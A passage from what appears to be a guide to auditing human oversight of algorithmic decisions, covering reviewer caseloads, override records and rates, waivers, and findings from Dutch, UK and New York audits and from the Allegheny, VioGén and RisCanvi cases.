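That is about 9.6 minutes for each of the 96,000 claims. A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute needs 7.5 minutes to read an 1,800-word file, which leaves about two minutes to compare the documents, apply the rules and record a decision.

Even 9.6 minutes is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers do nothing else. If meetings, training, phone calls and slow software take up a fifth of the day, the average falls to 7.7 minutes, barely enough time to read the file. The auditor should take hours worked from payroll and leave records, because staffing plans may include vacant posts. The yearly average can also hide busy periods. If 12,000 claims arrive in January instead of the usual 8,000, each gets about 6.4 minutes, even before subtracting time for other tasks.

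The auditor then compares the time available with the time proper reviews take. Suppose competent reviewers need five minutes for a simple claim and 25 minutes for a complicated one, and a fifth of claims are complicated. The average is nine minutes, so the agency needs 14,400 hours of review a year. Its ten reviewers have 12,320 hours left after their other work. The agency would need 12 reviewers, so if ten are clearing every claim on time, they must be rushing some reviews.

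Reviewers with too little time have to choose what to check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how well an AI reviewer found errors planted in financial summaries when the number of figures it could look up was limited. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. This isn't direct evidence about people, but a benefits reviewer with time to open only one document faces a similar limit.

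A light caseload doesn't prove that reviews are good. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the time participants spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with their accuracy. A statistical model that adjusted for their characteristics found that slower participants were more accurate, but they also wrongly changed more correct figures. The caseload calculation is therefore most useful for showing when reviews can't be adequate. If the agency had only three reviewers, each claim would get less than three minutes, and the auditor would hardly need a seeded-error test.

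### Whether reviewers can disagree in practice

Reviewers may have the formal authority to change a recommendation but avoid using it. TechDispatch describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, staff were rewarded for the number of debt notices they issued, and many of them processed notices without proper review. An auditor who read only the job descriptions could have missed both problems.

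The auditor can start by using a test account with a reviewer's permissions to try to change a recommendation in the software, counting the steps. If confirming a recommendation takes one click but changing it takes a two-page form and a manager's approval, the auditor should report this as a design weakness, even if managers approve every request.

The auditor next examines reporting lines, asking who appraises the reviewers, who sets their targets and whether the same manager is responsible for clearing the backlog. They then check the organisation chart against practice by following several disagreements from the reviewer's first note to the final decision. If a manager repeatedly sends claims back until the reviewer agrees with the AI, the reviewer has little authority, whatever the chart shows.

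Targets can pressure reviewers without any instruction from a manager. The auditor should collect bonus rules, team dashboards, appraisal forms and emails about performance. A target of 60 claims a day would allow seven minutes for each, and all other work would have to fit into that time. The agency may also measure reviewers' speed but not their accuracy. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes finding an error would then fall behind and get no credit for finding it.

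Reviewers can also put their employer's interests first without being told to. TechDispatch describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination and others from an AI without that feature. Participants showed no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving reviewers more authority won't necessarily protect claimants if the reviewers understand that the agency wants to spend less.

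The most revealing evidence may be how the agency has treated reviewers who disagreed with the AI. The auditor identifies the reviewers who changed the most recommendations, then looks at their appraisals, contract renewals, transfers and complaints. Suppose three of the ten reviewers received poor appraisals, and they were the three who disagreed with the AI most often. If appraisals were unrelated to disagreement, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 120. The agency might explain, perhaps correctly, that all three missed their targets. But if they missed them because careful review takes longer, the agency is penalising reviewers for doing the work it tells the public they do.

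The auditor should interview these reviewers without their managers present, and also interview people who have left. Former staff may be franker, but some will have grievances, so the auditor should check what they say against emails and appraisal records. In a team of ten, even an anonymous quotation can identify the speaker, so the report may have to describe a pattern without giving individual examples.

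The auditor can also test the managers who approve new versions of the system. They make too few decisions for the auditor to calculate a hit rate, but the auditor can give them an old test report with a known flaw and ask whether they would approve the version it describes. The auditor can also ask whether anyone has ever refused or delayed an approval, what happened to that person afterwards, and who could overrule them.

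## Testing whether overrides are recorded and what override rates mean

A reviewer at a benefits agency who spots a wrong AI recommendation helps the claimant only by overriding it. If the agency doesn't record the override, nobody can later check whether the reviewer was right, and the agency can't learn what its AI gets wrong. The agency may also cite its override rate as evidence that human review works. The auditor therefore checks whether the agency recorded every override, and then whether the overrides improved its decisions.

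### What an override record should hold

The ICO's audit toolkit expects organisations to log when a reviewer overrides an AI decision, the reasons for the override, and what the reviewer considered in making the final decision. It also expects a way to re-review or overturn decisions, for example "if there is one rogue human reviewer". To re-review one person's decisions, the agency must be able to list every override that person made, which is hard if overrides are recorded only as notes in each claimant's file.

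The toolkit doesn't list the fields. These would give an auditor enough to test, both for a claim and for a governance rule that somebody set aside:

| Field | Override of a recommendation | Override of a governance rule |
|---|---|---|
| What | Claim number, recommendation, system version, new outcome | The rule, and the release or period it should have covered |
| Who | The reviewer and anyone who approved the change | The person who asked and the person who approved |
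| When | Time of the change | Start date and expiry date |
| Authority | The reviewer's permissions that day | The policy clause that allows exceptions |
| Reason | The fact the AI got wrong, and the document that proves it | Why staff couldn't follow the rule, and the risk they accepted |
| Follow-up | Any appeal, reversal or correction to the system | Substitute checks, and the date the rule applied again |

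An auditor can verify little from an override reason such as "professional judgement". A more specific reason, such as "AI counted €180 of back pay as income, payslip page 2", takes a few seconds longer to write, and anyone with the file can check it.

The record also needs to name everyone who contributed to the override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, describe a large US city where an algorithm recommended whether judges should release defendants before trial. Before the judge decided, pretrial services officers could recommend departing from the algorithm, with a supervisor's approval. They did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. If the record named only the judge, an auditor couldn't tell where the harsher recommendation came from.

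### Finding overrides that nobody recorded

To find unrecorded overrides, the auditor sets the agency's override register aside and compares what the AI recommended with what the agency did. The recommendations come from the decision log and, for the 2,880 claims missing from it, from the server that runs the model. The outcomes come from the first decision letter sent to each claimant, so later changes on appeal don't count. The auditor joins the two lists by claim number, marks every claim where they differ, and only then looks those claims up in the register. Suppose this gives:

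| | In the register | Not in the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome differs from recommendation | 4,200 | 1,406 | 5,606 |
| Outcome matches recommendation | 0 | 90,394 | 90,394 |

About 25% of the overrides are undocumented. The agency would calculate an override rate of 4.4% from its register, but the actual rate is 5.8%.

Some differences have other explanations. The AI may have run again and changed its recommendation after a claimant sent a new payslip, so the auditor should use the last recommendation before the decision. The letter software may also have printed the wrong outcome. The table's 1,406 cases are those left after the auditor has ruled out such explanations.

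The zero in the table is also worth checking, because an override listed for a claim whose outcome matched the recommendation might mean that a manager reversed the reviewer before the letter went out.

The join misses an override if the reviewer changes the AI's input instead of its output. A reviewer who thinks a family deserves the benefit could type in a lower income and run the system again until it recommends approval, so that the recommendation and outcome match. The auditor can look for claims that were sent to the model several times within a few minutes with different figures each time. Many of these will be honest corrections, but they are still human decisions that changed the result, and the agency should be able to explain them. The join should also compare amounts, because a reviewer can approve a claim as recommended but halve the payment.

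The auditor then checks whether the undocumented overrides share a cause, as with missing log entries. If they all fall in the two weeks after a software update, the update may have broken the register's form. It would be more worrying if two reviewers had changed 1,100 recommended approvals to refusals without giving a reason.

### Why an override rate says little

Suppose the AI was wrong in 8% of cases, not the 5% assumed so far, and that changing a wrong recommendation always makes it right. Reviewer A catches half of the errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct recommendations:

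override rate = 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 5.84%

Reviewer B overrides the same share of recommendations but picks them at random, so only 8% of the recommendations B overrides are wrong.

| | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Errors added | Override rate | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 4.00% | 4.00% | 1.84% | 5.84% | 5.84% |
| Reviewer B | 0.47% | 7.53% | 5.37% | 5.84% | 12.9% |

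A's last two figures are equal only because A catches exactly half of the errors. If every reviewer at the agency worked like A, about 5,600 claimants a year would get the wrong outcome. If they all worked like B, about 12,400 would, compared with 7,680 if nobody reviewed anything. The override rate would be the same in both cases. In principle, a reviewer with that override rate could have an error rate anywhere from 2.16%, if every override was right, to 13.84%, if every override was wrong.

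When a decision has only two possible outcomes, overrides reduce errors if more than half of them are right. A's overrides are right 68% of the time. Managers who set a minimum override rate to prove that reviewers are independent do nothing to raise that share, and may encourage reviewers to behave like B.

Angelova and colleagues found something similar among real judges. Judges using the version of the tool in place from 2016 to early 2020 overrode 18% of its recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain. The judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. On that measure, 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, while 90% did worse than it would have done alone, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. Yet the more and less skilled judges overrode it at similar rates and for defendants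 who looked similar on paper.

### Comparing overrides with what happened later

To tell which overrides were right, an auditor needs to know the correct outcome, which is often visible for only some cases. For example, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

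They narrowed this range by using the city's near-random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges received similar defendants, so the lenient judges' cases gave evidence about people whom strict judges would have detained. The researchers then estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. Without matching these shares, a judge could look skilled simply by releasing hardly anyone. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The method still relies on extrapolation, and it needs a single measurable goal, which many decisions don't have.

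A trial in another US court gave a more favourable picture of judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports what it calls the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time and that, in a sample of 1,891, their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the tool. A later analysis of the trial found that the tool alone would have been harsher than the judges and made more errors. The study of the first court compared judges with an algorithm, while this trial compared judges who had one with judges who didn't. But an auditor who knew only the override rates, 18% in the first court and 30% in the second, couldn't have inferred either result.

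Selected outcomes can mislead, as they do in Catalonia's prisons, where a tool called RisCanvi estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, cites official figures for 410 prisoners granted temporary release in 2010. Of those the tool had rated a medium or high risk for violence, 42.7% did not reoffend while out. This isn't the tool's error rate, because staff had presumably chosen to release the prisoners they considered safer, and a "medium" rating doesn't predict that someone will reoffend. The tool has also changed since then, and began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016, according to Euronews (2024).

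The benefits agency has a similar problem, because appeals rarely reveal wrongful approvals. The auditor can avoid it by asking an independent expert to re-decide a random sample of overridden claims. If the expert agrees with the reviewer in 137 out of 200, about 68% of the overrides were right.

#### An accidental test in Allegheny County

Occasionally a fault shows how people respond to wrong recommendations, much as a seeded-error test would. Since August 2016, call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child being taken into care was high enough, the tool flagged the report for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

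For a time, faulty database queries gave the tool wrong inputs, making some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions between August 2016 and December 2017, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were also good at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others in that range.

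This is good evidence that experienced staff can override selectively, though they still investigated more than half of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake. These flags were mistakes only in the sense that the tool would have given a different score with the right inputs, and some of the families may have needed a visit anyway. The screeners could also see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived, advantages that reviewers elsewhere may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. The county has since fixed the fault and replaced the model more than once, so the percentages describe the tool's early use.

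### Comparing reviewers and affected groups

If the agency's ten reviewers all shared the average override rate, each would make about 561 overrides a year. If the agency assigns claims at random, chance alone would put a reviewer's count between about 516 and 606 in 95% of years. A reviewer with 200 or 1,100 overrides is therefore doing something different. The auditor can examine that reviewer's decisions first to find out whether the reviewer is careless or unusually good, which the count alone doesn't show.

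The auditor should also compare override rates between groups of claimants, separately for overrides that help the claimant and those that harm them, because a single rate would hide differences like those found in Kentucky and Virginia. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts earlier research on a pretrial risk tool that Kentucky introduced as a bail reform. The research found that judges ignored the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened the racial gap in releases. *Man and machine* describes a study of a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. Departures from that tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, but judges also spared many young people the longer sentences that the tool would have produced.

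In Allegheny County, overrides appear to have narrowed the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares screeners' decisions in 2016–18 with the results of always following the tool. Always following the tool would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Under the screeners' actual decisions, the rates were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

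The same analysis also shows that data errors can reverse a result. The researchers first found the tool alone more accurate than the screeners, 51.0% to 46.5%. After the county supplied a corrected dataset, the screeners came out ahead, 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers withdrew any firm conclusion about which was more accurate. The finding on racial gaps hardly changed. An auditor who compares overrides with outcomes should repeat the calculation with different reasonable exclusions and check which results hold.

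Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that comparing staff with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to use the tool alone. They instead compare decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. According to Allegheny County's undated page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, two of the three researchers belonged to the team that built the tool, and it is still in use. An evaluation by Stanford researchers, with data up to March 2021, also found smaller gaps. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises that evaluation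 and attributes the smaller gaps to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

These results are compatible, because staff using the tool may produce smaller gaps than either staff or the tool alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment that gave child-protection workers access to a similar tool for randomly chosen families, found less harm to children and smaller disparities. Workers' discussions also shifted towards topics the tool didn't cover, where a person has something to add.

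### Reading the reasons and following them up

The auditor can use the reasons reviewers give to tell useful overrides from noise. Suppose 300 entries say that the AI misread a payslip and 300 say that the claimant's address seemed doubtful. The auditor checks a sample of each against the files, and might find that the first reason is nearly always right and the second hardly better than chance. Angelova and colleagues similarly found that less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by court staff.

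A reviewer can sincerely give an incomplete reason for an override. *Man and machine* cites research in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The auditor should therefore compare a reviewer's stated reasons with the pattern of their decisions. If a reviewer always cites income but overrides mostly for claimants from one district, income may not be the whole explanation.

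The agency can also use recorded reasons to decide what to repair. Suppose reviewers record 640 times that the AI counted back pay as income. If they catch half of such errors, roughly another 640 claimants got the wrong outcome. The auditor asks who reads the register, whether anyone reported the fault to the technical team, and which version corrected it. After that correction, reviewers should record this reason less often. If it is just as common six months later, the agency has recorded the fault without fixing it, and reviewers are still dealing with it one claim at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners in Allegheny County might have noticed the faulty inputs if the tool had displayed them. A register with specific reasons might have helped too.

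### Checking the decisions where reviewers agreed

An override register contains no errors that reviewers missed. The worst failures of review may therefore leave no entry in it at all.

In Madrid in 2022, after Lobna Hemid reported her husband's violence, a police officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions about her and entered the answers into VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of further attacks. VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). An auditor who checked only the cases where officers changed the score would have missed this one.

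Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, published in 2022, reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The audit's text in the AI Incident Database adds that they raised the risk in only 5%, and less often when they felt overworked. TechDispatch treats the 95% as a reason to ask whether officers were exercising their own judgement, and that seems right. Agreement at that rate could be ideal if VioGén were right 95% of the time, but it is harder to defend officers raising the risk less often when they felt overworked, since their workload doesn't affect the tool's accuracy. Eticas worked from outside, using reverse engineering and interviews, without access to the official data, and its interviewees were not a representative sample. Its figures are also at least four years old, so they can't show how officers use the system today.

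The evidence on RisCanvi also doesn't establish whether prison staff agree with the tool in the right cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, written when the tool was eleven years old, reports that staff seemed to agree with it in the great majority of cases. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar, argues that both RisCanvi and VioGén have led professionals to disregard their own judgement. But agreement may also be reasonable. Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and somewhat more lenient. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found in an experiment that people made more accurate predictions with help from a machine-learning version of the tool.

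Two later findings affect how to interpret staff's agreement with the tool. The auditing firm Dribia, which had access to official data for 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, Euronews reported in August 2024. But it found that the tool failed to detect the high risk of reoffending among prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison. An auditor could check whether staff had overridden the tool for that group. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Staff had no current recommendation to accept or override in those cases, so the auditor should report how many cases had one before quoting any override rate. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

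At the benefits agency, the auditor can randomly select 400 of the 90,394 claims where the outcome matched the recommendation and have an expert decide them again. If 17 turn out to be wrong, that suggests about 3,840 missed errors in the year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2,300 to 6,100. The earlier sample suggested that about 3,840 of the 5,606 overrides were right and 1,766 were wrong. So the reviewers caught about half of the AI's errors, and about 5.8% of final decisions were wrong. These are reviewer A's results, and the auditor needed both samples to distinguish them from reviewer B's.

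### Waivers, emergency approvals and disabled safeguards

Managers can also override the rules that govern the AI system. A waiver is advance permission not to follow a rule, for example to release a new version without the required test on 500 old claims. An emergency approval lets somebody act at once with fewer signatures than usual, and others confirm the decision afterwards. A disabled safeguard is a technical control that someone has switched off, perhaps without a formal decision, such as the review step that the agency's managers turned off for two weeks.

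As with claims, the auditor looks for unrecorded cases by comparing what happened with what the rules required. The software's configuration history shows when the review step was off. The dates of test reports and releases show whether a version went live before its test. Logins to emergency accounts and changes to alert settings may reveal more cases. Each departure from the rules should have an entry in a register of exceptions. An empty register may mean that everyone followed the rules or that nobody writes exceptions down, and only these other records can show which.

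Exceptions are usually few enough for the auditor to read in full. For each, the auditor checks whether the approver had the authority to grant it and whether they stood to gain from it. A manager whose bonus depends on the backlog shouldn't approve suspending reviews to clear it. The auditor also checks when the exception ended. If a waiver expired on 15 March but the configuration history shows the review step still off until 2 April, the agency decided about 4,700 claims in those 18 days without a review or permission to skip it.

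Auditors should examine repeated exceptions even when each one has a good reason. If managers waived the same test for six of the last eight releases, the test is no longer required in practice, and the agency should either enforce it or openly drop it. If managers cite an emergency at the end of every financial year, the agency probably has a staffing problem. The best evidence of whether a waiver was justified is what happened next, so the auditor asks whether anyone ran the skipped test later and what the result was. The same questions apply when a frontier AI company departs from its safety framework.

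### Whether recording discourages justified overrides

Requiring reviewers to record overrides can discourage them from overriding. If a reviewer must explain every override but can confirm a recommendation with one click, a busy or nervous reviewer will confirm more often, including when the AI is wrong. TechDispatch notes that people may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A register that names reviewers gives them more reason to fear those consequences.

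Research on incentives supports this objection indirectly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats the recommendation as a default and is reluctant to depart from it, like a judge who hesitates to overrule a high-risk score. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with judges feeling less exposed to blame when an algorithm backs them. Neither study tested a record-keeping requirement. The closest evidence is an experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves.

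Evidence from Allegheny County suggests that making overrides harder reduces them but doesn't stop them. Before the county introduced its tool, staff investigated 58% of the reports that it would have flagged, and afterwards they investigated 71%. Some of that rise may be due to the need for a supervisor's approval, and some to the score itself. Staff still closed about a third of flagged reports without an investigation, and a larger share of those flagged by mistake.

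How much a requirement discourages overrides depends on what the agency asks for. Getting a supervisor's approval takes up someone else's time and may lead to an argument, while writing a short reason takes the reviewer half a minute. The requirement can also favour one outcome. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe rules under which Allegheny's screeners need approval to close a high-risk report but not to investigate a low-risk one. That may be sensible where missing a child in danger is the worse mistake, but a benefits agency that required approval only for overrides in the claimant's favour would be hard to defend.

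An agency can make the requirement to explain overrides less of a deterrent by also asking for a brief reason on some confirmations, letting reviewers act first and write later when a claimant is in urgent need, and judging reviewers on whether their overrides were right instead of how many they made. If the agency dropped the record altogether, it would protect bad overrides as much as good ones, and a claimant whom a reviewer wrongly refused would have no recorded reason to challenge.

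The agency can also test the objection. It could give the new form to five randomly chosen reviewers in January and to the other five in July, then compare the two groups' override rates for the months between. If the first group's rate fell from 5.8% to 4.5%, an expert would decide samples of both groups' claims again to find out which kinds of overrides had disappeared. Losing overrides like reviewer B's would leave claimants better off, but if the missing ones were mostly corrections, the form would need to be shorter.

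## What audits by public bodies and under audit laws have found

Public auditors and data protection regulators have examined real AI systems with some of the methods described so far. A New York City law and a European Union law also require companies to commission an audit every year. Most of this work has concerned policies, documents and access rights, and much less has tested whether reviewers caught wrong outputs or whether anyone recorded overrides.

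### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit is an independent state body that checks whether the Dutch government carries out its policies properly and efficiently. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced a framework for auditing algorithms because the government had no set of basic requirements. The framework groups its questions under governance, model and data, privacy, and IT management, with ethics as a fifth perspective across the other four.

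Several of the questions would suit the invented benefits agency, including whether the organisation keeps logs of the algorithm's operation, compares inputs with outputs to confirm that processing was complete, and has enough expert staff. One of the ethical principles is that people can check the algorithm's decisions. But an organisation could answer every question well without knowing how often its officials catch a wrong output.

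In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied the framework to nine algorithms. According to its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors deliberately chose algorithms with large effects on people or businesses and a high risk of improper use. The court warns against generalizing the results from this sample to the whole government.

Each organisation had to explain how it limited each risk and provide supporting documents. The auditors also held interviews, then sent their assessment back for comment and revised it. At least two people rated every control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high for any important element.

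Three of the nine algorithms passed: one that matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and one that alerts municipalities to welfare payments that may need checking. The algorithms for housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses failed mainly because of weak IT controls. The last three each had several weaknesses. The police used one to predict where and when incidents were likely, the migration service used one to find out whether a person was already registered, and the identity data office used one to check passport photographs.

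**Completeness and access.** The court's auditors checked whether organisations made the comparison that would reveal missing log entries, such as the benefits agency's 2,880, and found that they did not always do so. Organisations processing large numbers of cases often assumed that the algorithm was working if no error messages appeared, although an application can drop out without triggering one.

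Six of the nine organisations also didn't know whether only the necessary staff had access to the data and the algorithm, or permission to change it. They would therefore have struggled to show that nobody had made an improper change, though this doesn't prove that anyone did.

The auditors studied one algorithm, the risk model for pandemic business support, in more detail. It approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. It could not reject an application by itself. High-risk applications went to an official with the algorithm's advice on what to check, such as incomplete or contradictory information. The official examined the whole application and could ask the business for more information.

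The auditors learned this from interviews and process documents, so they didn't measure how carefully officials examined each application. The agency had used its experience to improve later versions of the model, but it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The court concluded that nobody could tell whether the agency had been right to approve or reject those applications.

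The identity data office had hired a supplier to build and run its photograph checker without clear agreements about the algorithm. The office didn't know which variables the system used and couldn't verify that it still worked properly. If the system rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often, the office might never find out. Opacity mostly didn't hinder the court's auditors, though, who could inspect the models in use and explain in broad terms how they worked.

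After the Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of nine government algorithms did not meet basic requirements, the state secretary for digitisation asked senior information and privacy officers in the departments whether it was responsible to keep using the six. Their answers satisfied the state secretary that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being, while the organisations worked on the weaknesses. The officers belonged to the government that the court had just criticised, so their view is weaker evidence than a second outside test would have been. Some organisations also disputed the findings. The court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying in its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

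A later survey raised doubts about whether Dutch auditors could list the systems to audit. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 70 organisations, which said they were using or had used 433 AI systems. The true number could be higher, because the organisations reported the systems themselves. They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433 systems, and only 5%, or about 22, appeared in the public algorithm register. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

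In February 2026, Dutch justice inspectors found errors in algorithms that the probation service used to estimate whether offenders would reoffend, and the service stopped using them, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Probation officers were supposed to apply their own judgement, so an auditor would want to know, as in Allegheny County, how many of the wrong scores they had noticed.

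### Guidance from five national audit offices

The Dutch court has also helped write guidance for other public auditors. Norway's audit office developed a white paper with data scientists from its counterparts in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom because little guidance existed, according to *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, an article in the journal of the international association of national audit offices. Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, describes the white paper on its page *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally agreed one on the subject. The white paper draws on scientific research, pilot audits and earlier audits of ordinary software projects, and includes a catalogue to help auditors plan their work.

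The white paper treats an audit of machine learning as partly an audit of the IT systems around the model, which fits what the Dutch auditors found. There were few completed audits to learn from when it was written. The UK National Audit Office says in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it was not seeing many examples of machine learning in public decision-making, though it expected more. The guidance therefore shows what experienced auditors thought they should ask, but there is less evidence on how well those questions work.

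### Recruitment tools in the United Kingdom

The UK's ICO audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The tools searched for candidates, scored applications or assessed people through games and interviews. The companies agreed to be audited. ICO staff reviewed policies, interviewed privacy and technical employees, and examined design documents and management information. The audits covered ten areas, including human review.

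According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), most providers had a person check outputs at some point. Where the check was a formal stage, the provider had trained staff in what to look for, how to record problems and what to do about them. Where it was informal, staff typically had no training, and their reviews were neither consistent nor thorough. The report does not count the errors that trained and untrained staff missed, so it does not show how much difference the training made.

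One provider did not check the results of its AI search tool. It relied on recruiters to report unsuitable candidates, but it hadn't made this clear to them or given them a way to do it. An auditor therefore could not have relied on the absence of complaints as evidence that the tool worked.

Other providers made good use of overrides by letting recruiters change the AI's grades, then examining the changed grades for patterns and tracking their number. They also checked a random sample of grades, which could reveal errors that recruiters had accepted. The ICO recommended that providers write down when people may override the algorithm, keep records of completed reviews with reasons, and have managers check samples of those reviews.

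The auditors made 296 recommendations across all ten areas. Organisations fully accepted 97% of them and partly accepted the rest. These figures don't show whether the recommendations were carried out. The ICO followed up with organisations that still had significant risks or compliance gaps.

The providers said that their tools only supported decisions by human recruiters. The ICO tested that claim in a second project, gathering evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's March 2026 report, concludes that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

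Most of the employers had believed their process included meaningful human involvement because they required hiring managers to look at the scores and select candidates by hand. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject the candidates.

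A single hiring process can give some candidates real review and others none, and an auditor who sampled only successful candidates would miss the problem.

Employers that had wrongly classed their tools as decision support had not put in place the legal safeguards for automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Key findings*. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which the ICO considered a good basis to build on.

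The second project is weaker evidence than the first in one respect. The ICO describes it as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and it didn't examine what happened to candidates, only the processes, so it can't show how many suitable people missed out on a job because nobody read their answers. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than average, so practice elsewhere could be worse.

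### New York's audits of government agencies

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, can audit state and city agencies. In a 2025 audit covering January 2019 to November 2024, the Comptroller examined AI at the state's Office for the Aging and its departments of corrections, motor vehicles and transportation. The Comptroller concluded that safeguards had not kept pace with the technology, Government Technology reported.

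None of the four agencies regularly checked its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Some employees had learned to use the tools, but none had received training in risks such as biased outputs, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. Without that training, staff are poorly equipped to notice when a system fails, and the Comptroller could identify this weakness in oversight without a seeded-error test.

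The auditors also found confusion about which systems the state's AI policy covered. The Office for the Aging wasn't sure whether a companion device for older people was covered. The motor vehicles department was the only one with its own AI oversight policies, yet it exempted its facial recognition system from review, even though state guidelines clearly class such systems as AI. A later audit of an agency's AI decisions could miss any system the agency leaves out in this way.

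New York City has a similar difficulty. According to City & State (2026), a report by the Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to say which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list, from March, contained a record number of tools. That is progress, but the list may still be incomplete.

### A narrow mandate: Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use such a tool. It was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

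The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. For a tool that scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum for it.

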